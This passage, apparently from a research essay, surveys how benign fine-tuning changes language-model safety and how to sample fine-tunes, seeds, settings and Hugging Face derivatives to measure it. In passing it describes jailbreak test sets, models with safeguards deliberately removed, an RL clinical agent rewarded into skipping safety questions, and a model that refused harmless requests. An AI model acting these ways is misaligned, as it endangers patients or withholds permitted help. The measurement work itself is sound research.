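(V_D + V_R)/n + (V_S + V_M)/(nk)

Adding seeds shrinks only the second term. The table uses invented standard deviations of 10 points between datasets, 6 between recipes, 3 between seeds and 2 between measurements. Every row uses 150 training runs.

| Datasets | Seeds per dataset | Standard error of the mean | Equivalent number of independent fine-tunes |
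|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 11.7 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 15 | 3.7 | 11 |
| 30 | 5 | 2.1 | 32 |
| 150 | 1 | 1.0 | 150 |

A researcher who trains on one dataset with 150 seeds learns little more than they would from a single run. This also limits estimates of the harmful share, because if the dataset is harmful, nearly all 150 runs will do harm.

The formula also treats measurement errors as independent, but models tested on the same prompts share any peculiarity of those prompts. For example, *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), which presents a benchmark for models that handle images and text, reports standard deviations below 0.5 points across three runs of one model with different seeds, but warns that this spread leaves out the largest source of uncertainty, the choice of test items.

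Studies differ on which source of variance is largest, mainly because they sample recipes differently. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) studied five image, text and protein tasks, with 200 runs for each source of randomness within training. Resampling the data changed the score most, largely because the test sets were small. New initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance, and repeating an automated search for good settings caused about as much as new initial weights. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) studied models that learn control tasks and found that settings caused more variation than seeds in 92% of the comparisons.

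Bouthillier and colleagues compared the final settings from each search, whereas the 160,000 runs include the poor settings tried along the way. Among the 160,000 runs, results near the top of the search varied much less. V_R is therefore small if the ensemble contains only well-tuned recipes and large if it contains every recipe a person might try. Bouthillier and colleagues also resampled single datasets, so their figures do not include differences as large as those between Alpaca and a hospital's records.

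### Thirty runs and 150 checkpoints

The most direct evidence on seeds and safety comes from Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on Dolly and on an equally large random subset of Alpaca (14,624 examples each), after removing safety-related questions. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times with different seeds, using low-rank adapters and the same settings throughout, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They tested every checkpoint on SORRY-Bench's 440 unsafe requests, and another model judged whether each response gave substantial help.

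In all four combinations, fine-tuning substantially raised the average harmfulness rate, which then stayed level or kept rising with further passes. The size of the increase depended on the seed. The largest gap was for Llama after four passes through Dolly, which scored 73% with one seed and 82% with another. Random sampling of the responses probably explains part of that gap. With 440 requests, the standard deviation of a score from this sampling is at most about two points, so the scores of five identical models would typically span up to four or five points.

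The study reports 150 checkpoints from 30 training runs. The main experiment produced 100 of them, from two models, two datasets, five seeds and five passes, and a control experiment on Llama produced the other 50. Checkpoints from the same run are even more closely related than runs with different seeds. The main experiment has a sample of only two for estimating the variance between datasets. It shows that the harm from Dolly and Alpaca doesn't depend on an unusual seed, but it can't show how often other datasets would do harm.

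Fraser and colleagues describe both starting models as instruction-tuned, but they link to the pages for the versions without instruction tuning. If they used those versions, the rise may mostly reflect models learning to answer requests at all, because they had little refusal training to lose.

In a smaller experiment with the opposite result, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service, and the model's harmfulness rate fell on average. They suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during or after fine-tuning, and the service's log does list a check against OpenAI's usage policies. If so, the process for fine-tuning a commercial model includes steps that users neither choose nor see.

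Other researchers use seeds to find out how large an effect must be to stand out from chance variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran one recipe, changing only the seed, which altered the adapter's initial values and the order of the data. The spread of the results was about twice the margin of 3.4 percentage points that a 1,000-question test would suggest. A study that trains one model per dataset can therefore attribute a bad result to the dataset when the seed caused it.

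### Training a model on its own answers

Fraser and colleagues ran a control experiment to separate the effect of the data's content from the effect of training itself. They had Llama answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then fine-tuned it on its own answers, again with five seeds per dataset. Harmfulness changed far less than when they used the original answers. After one pass through its own Dolly answers, the model was safer than before, and after more passes it was slightly less safe.

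One can think of this as a null mutation, a change with no intended content, though geneticists use the term for a mutation that disables a gene. The model goes through the same compression, adapter and optimizer as the others but receives nothing new, like a patient given a sham operation in a medical trial.

There is a mathematical reason to expect little change. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y to a question. Training on y moves the weights in the direction ∇log p(y), and averaging over answers drawn from the model itself gives

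Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

The average push m that an example gives to alignment is then also zero. For small updates, this makes harm and improvement equally likely, as with weight noise. The result holds only at the starting weights and only for answers sampled from the model's exact probabilities. After the first step, the stored answers no longer match the updated model's probabilities. Repeated passes also train the model to favour the particular answers that were sampled.

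Filtering the answers can remove the cancellation altogether, because keeping only correct answers gives the training a direction. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions. Its accuracy on other tasks, including two safety tests, fell by an average of 34.6 points, compared with 28.9 points after training on a larger model's answers. The learning rate was also five times that of Fraser and colleagues. A model's own answers are therefore a usable control if they are unfiltered and the update stays small.

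### Same training, different weaknesses

Two models fine-tuned with different seeds can have the same harmfulness rate but fail on different prompts. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with five seeds per task. On a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.24 points between seeds, but two models trained with different seeds gave different answers to about 5% of the questions. Similarly, an alignment effect of zero can hide changes that cancel out.

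In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Chang, Kuo and colleagues traced such differences to pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. For each of 25 text corpora, they took three one-billion-weight models whose pretraining had differed only in the seed. They gave each one the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models. They tested each model 20 times on each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get around refusals. Then they compared how often each prompt succeeded against different models, correcting for sampling noise.

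| What two models have in common | Average correlation across prompts |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same corpus but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Changing the order of the safety examples left a model's weak points almost unchanged. Repeating the pretraining changed them considerably, and also changing the corpus changed them only slightly more. This ordering held for all 25 corpora. Of 91 attack templates, the same one was most successful against both models in 67% of pairs of models from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same corpus.

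Reusing the pretraining seed hardly made the resulting models more alike. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed, on their own computers. After safety training, the average correlation among the three versions was 0.844, much closer to the figure for models from separate pretraining runs than for models that shared one. Tiny differences in processor arithmetic are apparently enough to produce a different model.

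By contrast, the corpus accounted for 49% of the variance between models in the attacks' overall success rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%. Chang and colleagues give wide intervals for these shares, from 12% to 70% for the corpus. Comparisons of two corpora using one model per corpus ranked them in the wrong order in 23.4% of cases.

These models had safety training rather than benign fine-tuning, and none has more than a billion weights. But if weak points persist through fine-tuning as they do through a reordering of safety examples, all fine-tunes of one Llama model share weaknesses that another model trained on the same text would not have. The starting model is another random draw, made before the dataset is drawn, and a study of 500 fine-tunes of one model includes only one such draw.

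### Choosing a range for each setting

Seeds have an obvious distribution, the uniform one, since nobody has a reason to prefer one seed over another. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, has no obvious distribution. Suppose a researcher draws it at random between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³. A uniform draw makes every interval of equal length equally likely, whereas a log-uniform draw makes every factor of ten equally likely. The last column of the table gives an invented figure for the harmful share in each band.

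| Learning rate | Uniform draw | Log-uniform draw | Harmful share in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 0.9% | 33.3% | 20% |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 9.0% | 33.3% | 50% |
| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 90.1% | 33.3% | 90% |

The overall harmful share is 86% when the learning rate is drawn uniformly and 53% when it is drawn log-uniformly, although each learning rate has the same effect in both cases. The uniform draw has a higher median learning rate, about 5 × 10⁻⁴ compared with 3 × 10⁻⁵. Lowering the upper limit to 10⁻⁴ reduces the harmful share to 47% for the uniform draw and 35% for the log-uniform draw. A researcher's choice of limits and distribution can therefore change the result from 35% to 86%.

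The log-uniform draw is more natural for a quantity that people adjust by factors, because changing the units of the learning rate does not affect it. It still needs limits, because there are infinitely many factors of ten between zero and infinity, and no distribution can give them all the same probability. Bouthillier and colleagues similarly point out that the choice of range for a grid is arbitrary and can be an uncontrolled source of variance.

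The invented shares rise with the learning rate because larger updates usually do more damage. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark of how well safety methods survive benign fine-tuning, reports that robustness fell steadily as the learning rate increased from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. More passes over the training data can also do more damage. *GR-SAP* (2026) reports that harmfulness kept rising as models trained on the mathematics datasets GSM8K and MATH.

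Much of this variation may be captured by a single quantity, the KL divergence, which measures how differently two models distribute probability over possible texts. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), models fine-tuned on GSM8K with a wide range of settings scored lower on safety the further they had diverged from the starting model, and the drop was smaller for larger models. A researcher could therefore draw the divergence at random and choose settings that produce it. That would make different methods more comparable, but the researcher would again have to choose the limits and shape of the distribution, this time for divergences.

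Drawing each setting independently also creates combinations that few people would use, such as the highest learning rate with the most passes over the data. The same value of a setting can have different effects under different training methods. Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned image classifiers with two optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes. The weights ended up at an average distance from the starting model of 448 with AdamW and 3.2 with plain gradient descent.

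### Grids and tuned settings

Falk and colleagues' collection is a model zoo, a population of networks that researchers train for others to study. Most zoos use a grid, in which researchers list a few values for each setting and train a model for every combination. This makes the ensemble explicit and repeatable, but every combination counts equally, however many people use it.

Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues (2022) show in *Model Zoos* how much the design matters. For several image datasets, they built one zoo with fixed settings and 1,000 seeds, and others from a grid of settings with ten seeds per combination. The table gives the accuracy of their small networks, with standard deviations in brackets.

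| Dataset | Fixed settings, 1,000 seeds | Grid of settings, random seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 91.1% (0.9) | 79.9% (30.7) |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 72.7% (1.0) | 68.4% (23.7) |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 71.1% (8.0) | 35.9% (24.3) |

A standard deviation of 30 points around an average of 80% means that some of the digit networks learned almost nothing. Schürholt and colleagues wanted diversity, and failed networks are useful for studying how training goes wrong, but few people would deploy one. These networks also started from random weights, so their spread isn't direct evidence about fine-tuning, where even a bad training recipe starts from a working model.

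The vision transformer zoo contains 24 fine-tunes of each of ten pretrained models, again chosen for diversity rather than performance. For much of their analysis, Falk and colleagues kept only models with a validation accuracy above 65%. The average distances they report imply that about 72% of the remaining models used AdamW, compared with half in an even grid. This filter therefore removed mostly models that had barely moved from their pretrained weights.

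Most users tune their settings until the model does its new task well, and a researcher can imitate them by keeping the most accurate recipe for each dataset. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) argues that safety comparisons should take capability into account. Tuning excludes recipes that change nothing and recipes that wreck the model, so its effect on the share of harmful models depends on how many of each were among the settings tried. In Chen, Razin and colleagues' supervised runs, reaching high accuracy on the new task typically required a high learning rate, which often made the model much worse outside that task. A low rate avoided much of this damage but never reached the same accuracy, even with more passes over the data. Users who tune only for their own task would therefore tend to choose the more damaging recipes.

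### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The recipe also includes the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Most studies of benign fine-tuning have used supervised fine-tuning.

Chen, Razin and colleagues compared the two methods on the same tasks. The supervised runs trained on answers from a larger model, and the reinforcement learning runs used a common algorithm called GRPO. The table shows the average drop in performance, in percentage points, on tasks outside the training. A negative number is an improvement.

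| Model | Training task | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Following instructions | 27.8 | 3.4 |
| | General knowledge | 38.5 | −0.2 |
| | Arithmetic puzzles | 36.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Following instructions | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| | General knowledge | 14.6 | 0.2 |
| | Arithmetic puzzles | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Reinforcement learning had this advantage without generally doing worse on the new tasks. It improved Llama by 60 points on the puzzles, compared with 26 for supervised training, although supervised training produced larger gains in following instructions. The averages combine the two safety tests with mathematics and other abilities, so they do not isolate the effect on alignment.

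The difference seems to come from whether the model trains on its own answers. Removing the penalty for diverging from the starting model had little effect in most cases. Supervised training also avoided most of the loss when the current model generated new answers before each pass. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from dozens of models per method, trained with different settings. In its language model experiments, a single curve based on KL divergence on the new task explained 71% of the variance in forgetting across methods. Chen, Razin and colleagues found a weaker relation, with a correlation of 0.52.

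For safety in particular, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, derive a condition under which reinforcement learning does no harm. Let s be the probability that a type of response is safe and g the probability that it earns the reward. Ideal training multiplies the frequency of each type by a factor proportional to w = exp(g/β), where β sets the penalty for diverging from the starting model. The average safety then changes by

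Cov(s, w) / E(w)

This is the selection term of the Price equation, applied to responses inside one model rather than to models in a population. If safety and reward are unrelated, the covariance is zero and average safety stays the same.

Their measurements fit this only loosely. On average, the harmfulness rate fell by 3.2 percentage points in models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics or code and rose by 24.8 points in supervised models, but the two groups differed in training data and starting models. The reinforcement learning sample is also small. Despite its average decrease, four of its six models became more harmful on the largest of the five prompt lists, some by amounts within the margin of error. The two that improved were both trained from a specialist mathematics model that started at 63%. Another was trained from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the starting model of both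 supervised models. Its rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, much less than the supervised models' rates, which reached 27.5% and 50.3%.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on the same questions and found mixed results on general abilities. Reinforcement learning scored slightly higher on a test of truthfulness, and supervised training scored higher on a test of detecting made-up statements. The paper cautions that the comparison still did not match total computation or the amount of generated text.

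Reinforcement learning can make a model less safe when safe behavior lowers its reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes a model that handles requests to refill prescriptions. Supervised training on a safety protocol raised its score on high-risk cases from 0.151 to 0.195, partly by making it ask more questions. Reinforcement learning then raised its overall score from 0.318 to 0.431 by making it ask fewer, but its high-risk score fell to 0.032, below the untrained model's. In Cho and colleagues' terms, the covariance was negative, because the questions that protected high-risk patients lowered the reward on ordinary cases. Defining an ensemble that includes reinforcement learning therefore requires a distribution of reward functions, just as defining a supervised one requires a distribution of datasets.

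## Derivatives collected from real use

Inventing random fine-tunes requires a researcher to choose probabilities for datasets, settings and rewards. The researcher can instead sample derivatives that people have made for their own purposes and published, which avoids guessing which datasets or learning rates people use. The resulting distribution still depends on which derivatives people publish, which ones the researcher treats as the same model, and how much weight the researcher gives each one.

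### Drawing the sample

The researcher chooses a starting model and lists its derivatives as of a fixed date, because the population changes daily. A model's page on Hugging Face can have a tag that names its parent and the type of change, and the researcher can follow these tags to build a family tree. The tree that Laufer and colleagues drew for Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, contains 146 derivatives. Of the original model's 18 children, only five are fine-tunes, and the other 13 are quantized copies.

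The researcher next decides which entries to keep, and might exclude quantized copies, merges, models that no longer load, or fine-tunes that fail the chosen test for "benign". The researcher then draws models at random from those that remain and gives each one the same safety test as its parent, with the same prompts and settings.

Comparing each model with its parent, rather than with the original model at the root of the tree, measures the effect of each modification separately. Suppose one fine-tune scores 10 points below the original and has 20 children that score the same as it does. A comparison with the original would count all 21 models as harmful changes, even though only the first fine-tune lowered the score and the other 20 left it unchanged.

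### Directional change on Hugging Face

Laufer and colleagues studied the 1.86 million models then on the site, the largest such collection at the time. They treated each model's metadata (licence, languages, task and other tags) like DNA and compared relatives. Models in the same family had more similar metadata than random pairs did. But two fine-tunes of the same parent were, on average, more alike than either was to the parent, which undirected mutation would not produce.

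A simple model shows why. Let each child differ from its parent by a shift b that all the children share, plus an individual deviation with mean squared length σ². The expected squared distances are then

parent to child: |b|² + σ²

child to child: 2σ²

With no shared shift, as with isotropic noise in the weights, siblings are further from each other than from their parent. They are closer to each other only if the shared shift outweighs the individual differences (|b|² > σ²). Laufer and colleagues measured similarity between texts, not distance between points, so the formula is only an analogy, but they also concluded that the changes are directed.

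They also compared the licences, tasks and languages listed for parent and child models. Licences differed in 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs. A single ordering of the 20 most common licences matched the direction of 84% of these changes, compared with about half expected by chance. Licences tended to change from commercial ones, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, to permissive ones, sometimes against the parent's terms. The listed task changed in 23% of pairs, again mostly in one direction. Child models listed fewer languages than their parents and shifted strongly towards English.

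None of these traits describes how a model behaves. A child with a new licence and an English-only tag may refuse more burglary requests than its parent, fewer, or the same number. Some of the shared shift may come from software that fills in the same tags for everyone who uses it. The study therefore doesn't show whether derivatives tend to be more or less aligned than their parents, but it does make it harder to defend the assumption that real derivatives scatter evenly around them.

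An average over sibling pairs mostly describes the few largest families, because a parent with 500 children contributes 124,750 pairs. The data contain almost 120 million sibling pairs, compared with about 191,000 parent–child links by fine-tuning.

The makeup of the population depends on the unit of counting. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) reports the derivatives listed for Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, on 7 January 2026: 845 fine-tunes, 617 adapters, 230 quantized versions and 25 merges. About 85% of these entries therefore involved training.

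*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. More than half of the 1.88 million models had fewer than 200 downloads, and the remaining 851,000 accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. About half of all downloads went to 2,875 models, which annotators labelled by hand, including how each was derived. Weighted by downloads, supervised fine-tunes made up 21%, models with continued pretraining (further training on large amounts of general text) 16%, and quantized versions 4%. These shares include image generators and text classifiers, so they do not describe chat models in particular.

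### What the list leaves out

Most private fine-tunes never appear on a public list. A hospital that trains a model on patient records has good reason not to upload it, and customers who fine-tune a commercial model through the developer's own service usually can't upload theirs. There seems to be no public count of such models. If public fine-tunes were a tenth of the total and 60% of them were harmful, the harmful share of all fine-tunes could be anywhere from 6% to 96%, depending on the private ones. Narrowing that range would require evidence about the private models or an argument that they resemble the public ones, not just a larger public sample.

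The public list also contains few failed models, because people have little reason to upload one that produces gibberish. Some researchers apply a similar filter on purpose. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) trained 264 models to study common fine-tuning methods and excluded 29 before the analysis. Ten had broken down numerically, and 19 had become unusually bad at conversation. The researchers reasoned that few people would use such models, but acknowledged that excluding them might understate the worst damage.

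Their figures allow a rough check of how much the exclusion mattered. One of the methods, Prompt-Tuning, leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a few artificial tokens placed before the user's text. In one setting, after the exclusions, it lowered the average safety score by 6.3 points. A separate check of the judging used all twelve models trained in that setting. They gave harmful responses 28.8% of the time, compared with an average of 18.7% for the starting models, which implies that the safety score fell by about 10 points. The broken models probably account for most of the difference between 6.3 and 10. For the other three methods, the two calculations agree to within about 0.2 points.

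Some models also become unavailable after publication, and Longpre and colleagues could include only those that were still public when they collected their data. If a site removes dangerous models, or embarrassed uploaders delete them, a list made later will understate how common such models were among all those published.

The derivatives that remain are often poorly documented. Laufer and colleagues found that a child's model card, the page that describes it, was on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivatives had cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated". Han and Takahashi collected 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters of four small models and used a keyword search to find the 1,298 whose descriptions mentioned training or safety. They then used a language model to check those descriptions, and it found that 362 named the training dataset, 147 mentioned safety,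 and only 65 documented the task, method, dataset and safety.

Testing whether a model's training data is benign requires access to the data, so the test could hardly be applied beyond those 362 models. Restricting the sample to them introduces another bias, since people who describe their dataset may also train more carefully, or may work for organizations that publish papers. Missing parent tags cause a similar problem, because a fine-tune drops out of the family tree if its uploader does not name the parent.

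### What the list repeats

One set of weights can appear on Hugging Face many times, compressed for different software or copied to different accounts, so a repository (a page with its files) need not hold a new model. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) shows how much this duplication can change a count. It covers repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026 that are connected with the deliberate removal of models' safeguards.

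| What the count includes | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Everything | 12,360 |
| Models only, without 178 datasets | 12,182 |
| Also without 8,164 compressed copies | 4,018 |
| Also without 547 merges | 3,471 |

The choice of rule also changes how much weight each producer gets. One producer published 192 of the 3,471 originals, or 5.5%. Other people made about 1,800 compressed copies of those 192 models, which raises the producer's share to about 17% when originals and copies are counted together. Three accounts made 52% of all the copies. One of them, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from the site, so anyone repeating the count today would get a smaller number even though people had made those copies.

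The harmful share depends on which derivatives are counted, as an invented catalogue of 1,000 distinct models illustrates. In 100 of them, somebody deliberately removed the safeguards. All 100 score below their parents, and they have an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, the average that 10a Labs found. The other 900 have no copies, and half of them score below their parents. The harmful share is 50% if the deliberate removals are left out, 55% if each distinct model is counted once, and 64% if every repository is counted, including the copies.

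A study of what fine-tuning does should remove compressed copies so that each fine-tune counts once, but a study of the models in circulation should keep the compressed versions and test each as a change in its own right. Many people run only the compressed version, which can behave differently from its source. In the tests that accompanied the weight-noise experiments, four-bit compression roughly doubled Llama-3's harmfulness rate on one measure.

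### Counting parents, descendants or downloads

Even a complete list without duplicates does not determine how much each entry should count. Suppose people modify three parent models. The first and second parents have one descendant each, and each descendant scores 1 point below its parent. The third parent has ten descendants, which each score 1 point above it. These numbers and the download figures in the last row are invented.

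| What counts once | First parent (−1) | Second parent (−1) | Third parent (+1) | Mean effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each parent | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.33 |
| Each descendant | 1 | 1 | 10 | +0.67 |
| Each download of a descendant | 9,000 | 500 | 500 | −0.90 |

The transmission term of the Price equation, E(wΔz), uses the same weighting by descendants. Here that term is (−1 − 1 + 10)/3, or 2.67. Dividing it by the average number of descendants, 4, gives the +0.67 in the table. Frank splits the term further into the plain average, which contributes 4 × (−0.33) = −1.33, and the covariance between a parent's fitness and the change in its descendants, which contributes +4. The population improves because people mostly modify the third parent, even though modification lowers the score for the other two.

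A plain random sample of derivatives already has this weighting, since each draw is ten times as likely to come from a parent with ten descendants as from a parent with one. A study that trains the same number of fine-tunes from each of four starting models weights those parents equally. To forecast the population's average, it would have to reweight its results by how often people modify each parent.

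The number to use is the original parent's descendant count, not the modified model's. If a fine-tune improves on its parent and later gains ten children of its own, those children belong in the next generation's selection term, because they result from the fine-tune's high score. Counting them as part of the first change would mix selection into a measurement of mutation.

Weighting by downloads measures how a typical downloaded derivative differs from its parent. Longpre and colleagues stress that downloads are only a proxy for use. They counted at most one download per user per day, but automatic software tests still download old models without putting them to any use. For some analyses they therefore counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation, which also excludes genuine use of older models. A single download can also put a model on a server with a million users or on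 a laptop where nobody uses it again.

Longpre and colleagues sometimes counted downloads of a fine-tune toward the model it came from, which makes sense for measuring a developer's influence. This would not work for studying alignment effects, because each fine-tune's effect needs its own weight.

### Choosing methods and datasets by frequency

A researcher can also use the population of published models to decide what to train, rather than testing those models directly. Taraghi and colleagues did this for adapters and related methods that train few parameters. They collected metadata for about 835,000 Hugging Face models, found 49,982 with a readable configuration file for such a method, and counted the methods, model families and datasets. They then used four of the five most common methods to train their own models, starting from Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral chat models with 7 or 8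 billion parameters. The remaining method did not work with all four model families.

They measured safety with HEx-PHI, the list of harmful requests also used in several of the Alpaca experiments. The table shows results averaged over the four starting models for one setting, supervised training for five passes at a low learning rate. IA³ is a method that learns to rescale some of a model's internal signals, and P-Tuning is a relative of Prompt-Tuning.

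| Method | Published models that use it | Average change in safety, in points |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 48,007 | +4.9 |
| Prompt-Tuning | 640 | −6.3 |
| P-Tuning | 448 | −15.3 |
| IA³ | 100 | +1.0 |

The same measurements give a mean alignment effect of −3.9 points if the four methods count equally, and +4.6 if each is weighted by its number of published models, because LoRA then gets 98% of the weight. The equally weighted mean is also more sensitive to one method's settings. When Taraghi and colleagues gave P-Tuning 50 artificial tokens instead of 20, its average effect changed from −15.3 to +2.3. That would raise the equally weighted mean to +0.5 but the other only to about +4.7.

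Across all settings and the 235 models that remained after exclusions, safety fell by an average of 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant. This average includes a similar number of runs for each method, so it reflects the range of methods available more than how often people use each one. The study also trained equal numbers of Qwen and Mistral models, although Qwen appeared in the configuration files more than three times as often (13,421 against 3,908). On average, safety rose slightly in Qwen and fell most clearly in Gemma, while Mistral's results varied widely. Mistral also had far more room to improve than the others, since only 55% of its responses were safe at the start.

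Frequency was much less useful for choosing datasets. The most common one, a collection for classifying tweets, appeared in 432 of the 49,982 models, less than 1%. Taraghi and colleagues passed over such classification sets and chose two conversational ones, UltraFeedback (257 models) and UltraChat (124), which together account for about 0.8% of the models. The true share may be higher, since many uploaders name no dataset. But when the most common datasets are this rare, researchers learn little about the rest by studying them. The team later added a set of programming exercises, which they chose for contrast rather than frequency. Training on it lowered overall safety significantly, but the results did not differ significantly from those of conversational training under matched settings.

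### Published fine-tunes tested against their counterparts

Two studies from 2026 tested models that other people had published. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested whether medical fine-tuning makes models safer. It paired 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and had each control a simulated robot in a patient's room. The robot received 270 harmful orders, such as ignoring an alarm or giving one patient another's medicine. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's principles of ethics.

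Seven of the 14 medical models had a lower violation rate than their counterparts. Across all 14, the average rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45). The direction of the difference varied by developer. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their counterparts, while the Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models were less safe. Google's MedGemma was less safe in its 4-billion-weight version and safer in its 27-billion-weight version.

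Medical fine-tunes are a natural example of changes that nobody meant to be harmful, and here the harmful share is about half. Treating the pairs as independent gives a 95% interval of 23% to 77%, but the true interval is wider because the 14 models come from only six series, whose members share data and methods. The general-purpose counterpart also may not be the exact model that the developers started from. If both were trained from the same pretrained model, the difference between them includes the effects of whatever the general-purpose model's developers did. Unlike most studies of Alpaca, this one left plenty of room to lower the violation rate, which was above 60% for every Llama-family model in it.

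Han and Takahashi drew their panel from their census of small models. They hand-picked a varied set of well-documented derivatives and kept two families for testing, with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B as the reference models. They deliberately included unsafe variants, one with its refusals removed and one trained on harmful data. They also counted the pretrained Llama-3.2-1B as a fine-tune, although it is the ancestor of the reference model.

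Each model answered prompts from five lists of harmful or manipulative requests (the safety score) and five lists of requests related to cyberattacks (the cyber score). Three language models judged the answers by majority vote. The results show how the inclusion rules affect the conclusion. In the table, a negative effect means that the model did worse than the reference model.

| Models counted | Worse on safety | Mean safety effect | Worse on cyber | Mean cyber effect |
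|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 9 of 12 | −3.0 | 6 of 12 | −4.0 |
| Without the ancestor | 8 of 11 | −1.7 | 5 of 11 | −1.2 |
| Also without the two unsafe variants | 6 of 9 | −1.6 | 5 of 9 | −1.9 |
| Also without two models trained for safety work | 5 of 7 | −0.1 | 3 of 7 | +2.5 |

The share of models that did worse on safety stays between two thirds and three quarters under every rule. The mean effect on safety shrinks from −3.0 points to almost zero, and the mean effect on cyber changes sign. With seven to twelve hand-picked models, none of these figures is a good estimate for the wider population. They do show that decisions about two or three models can change the results by more than the difference a study is looking for.

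Dropping the unsafe variants had surprisingly little effect on the safety figures. The model with its refusals removed scored only 1.9 points below its reference, while a model trained on a content-safety dataset scored 14.2 points below. The effect may be small partly because every model received the same standing instructions to refuse unsafe requests, which could have produced refusals that would not occur without them. Han and Takahashi caution that the results do not estimate how each model behaves with its own usual instructions.

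The largest improvement was in a Qwen model trained to use software tools. It scored 18.5 points higher on safety than its reference model, enough to offset several of the declines. But it also scored 29.7 points lower on a test of accepting harmless requests, so much of its apparent safety gain may come from refusing more requests of all kinds.

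## How sixteen fine-tunes give different answers

Han and Takahashi chose their twelve models by hand, so leaving out two or three could easily change the result. A designed experiment can be just as sensitive, even if the researchers train every model on every dataset and test them all in the same way. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, published in June 2026 by Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council, reports such an experiment, with harmfulness rates for 16 benign fine-tunes made with ordinary low-rank adapters. Most were more harmful than their starting models, but whether they were more harmful on average depends on which datasets and models one includes.

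### The experiment

The researchers started from four chat models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, where the last number gives the size in billions of weights. They trained each on five benign English datasets.

| Dataset | Content | Training examples | Average answer length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca15k | General instructions | 12,750 | 676 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 7,473 | 288 |
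| Science10k | Science questions with written reasoning | 8,500 | 339 |
| ARC | Multiple-choice school science | 2,201 | 1 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false questions about a passage | 9,064 | 4 |

For each model and dataset, the researchers tried four adapter settings. The rank was 16 or 64, and the adapter changed either two kinds of matrix in the attention layers or all the network's linear layers. Each run made five passes through the data, and they tested a checkpoint after every pass. In total, there were 80 training runs and 400 checkpoints.

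The safety test had 1,840 harmful prompts from four lists. Of these, 700 came from BeaverTails-Eval, 440 from SORRY-Bench, 200 from XSTest, and 500 from a larger BeaverTails collection that GPT-4o had filtered for clearly harmful intent. Meta's Llama Guard 3 judged whether each response was harmful. For some comparisons, the judge model released with SORRY-Bench also judged whether the response complied with the request. A response can comply without being harmful, for instance by answering a loaded question with safe general information.

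Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that most studies of fine-tuning and safety choose their training settings arbitrarily. To avoid this, their main table lists, for each model and dataset, the harmfulness of the most accurate of the 20 checkpoints. They leave out Alpaca because open-ended instructions have no single correct answer to score. The four remaining datasets, each used with four models, give 16 fine-tunes.

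### Sixteen changes

The next table shows the harmfulness rates after fine-tuning, in per cent, with the change from the starting model in brackets. A positive change means the model became more harmful, so the alignment effect has the opposite sign. The paper reports the rates. The changes, and the counts and averages based on them, are new calculations from its figures.

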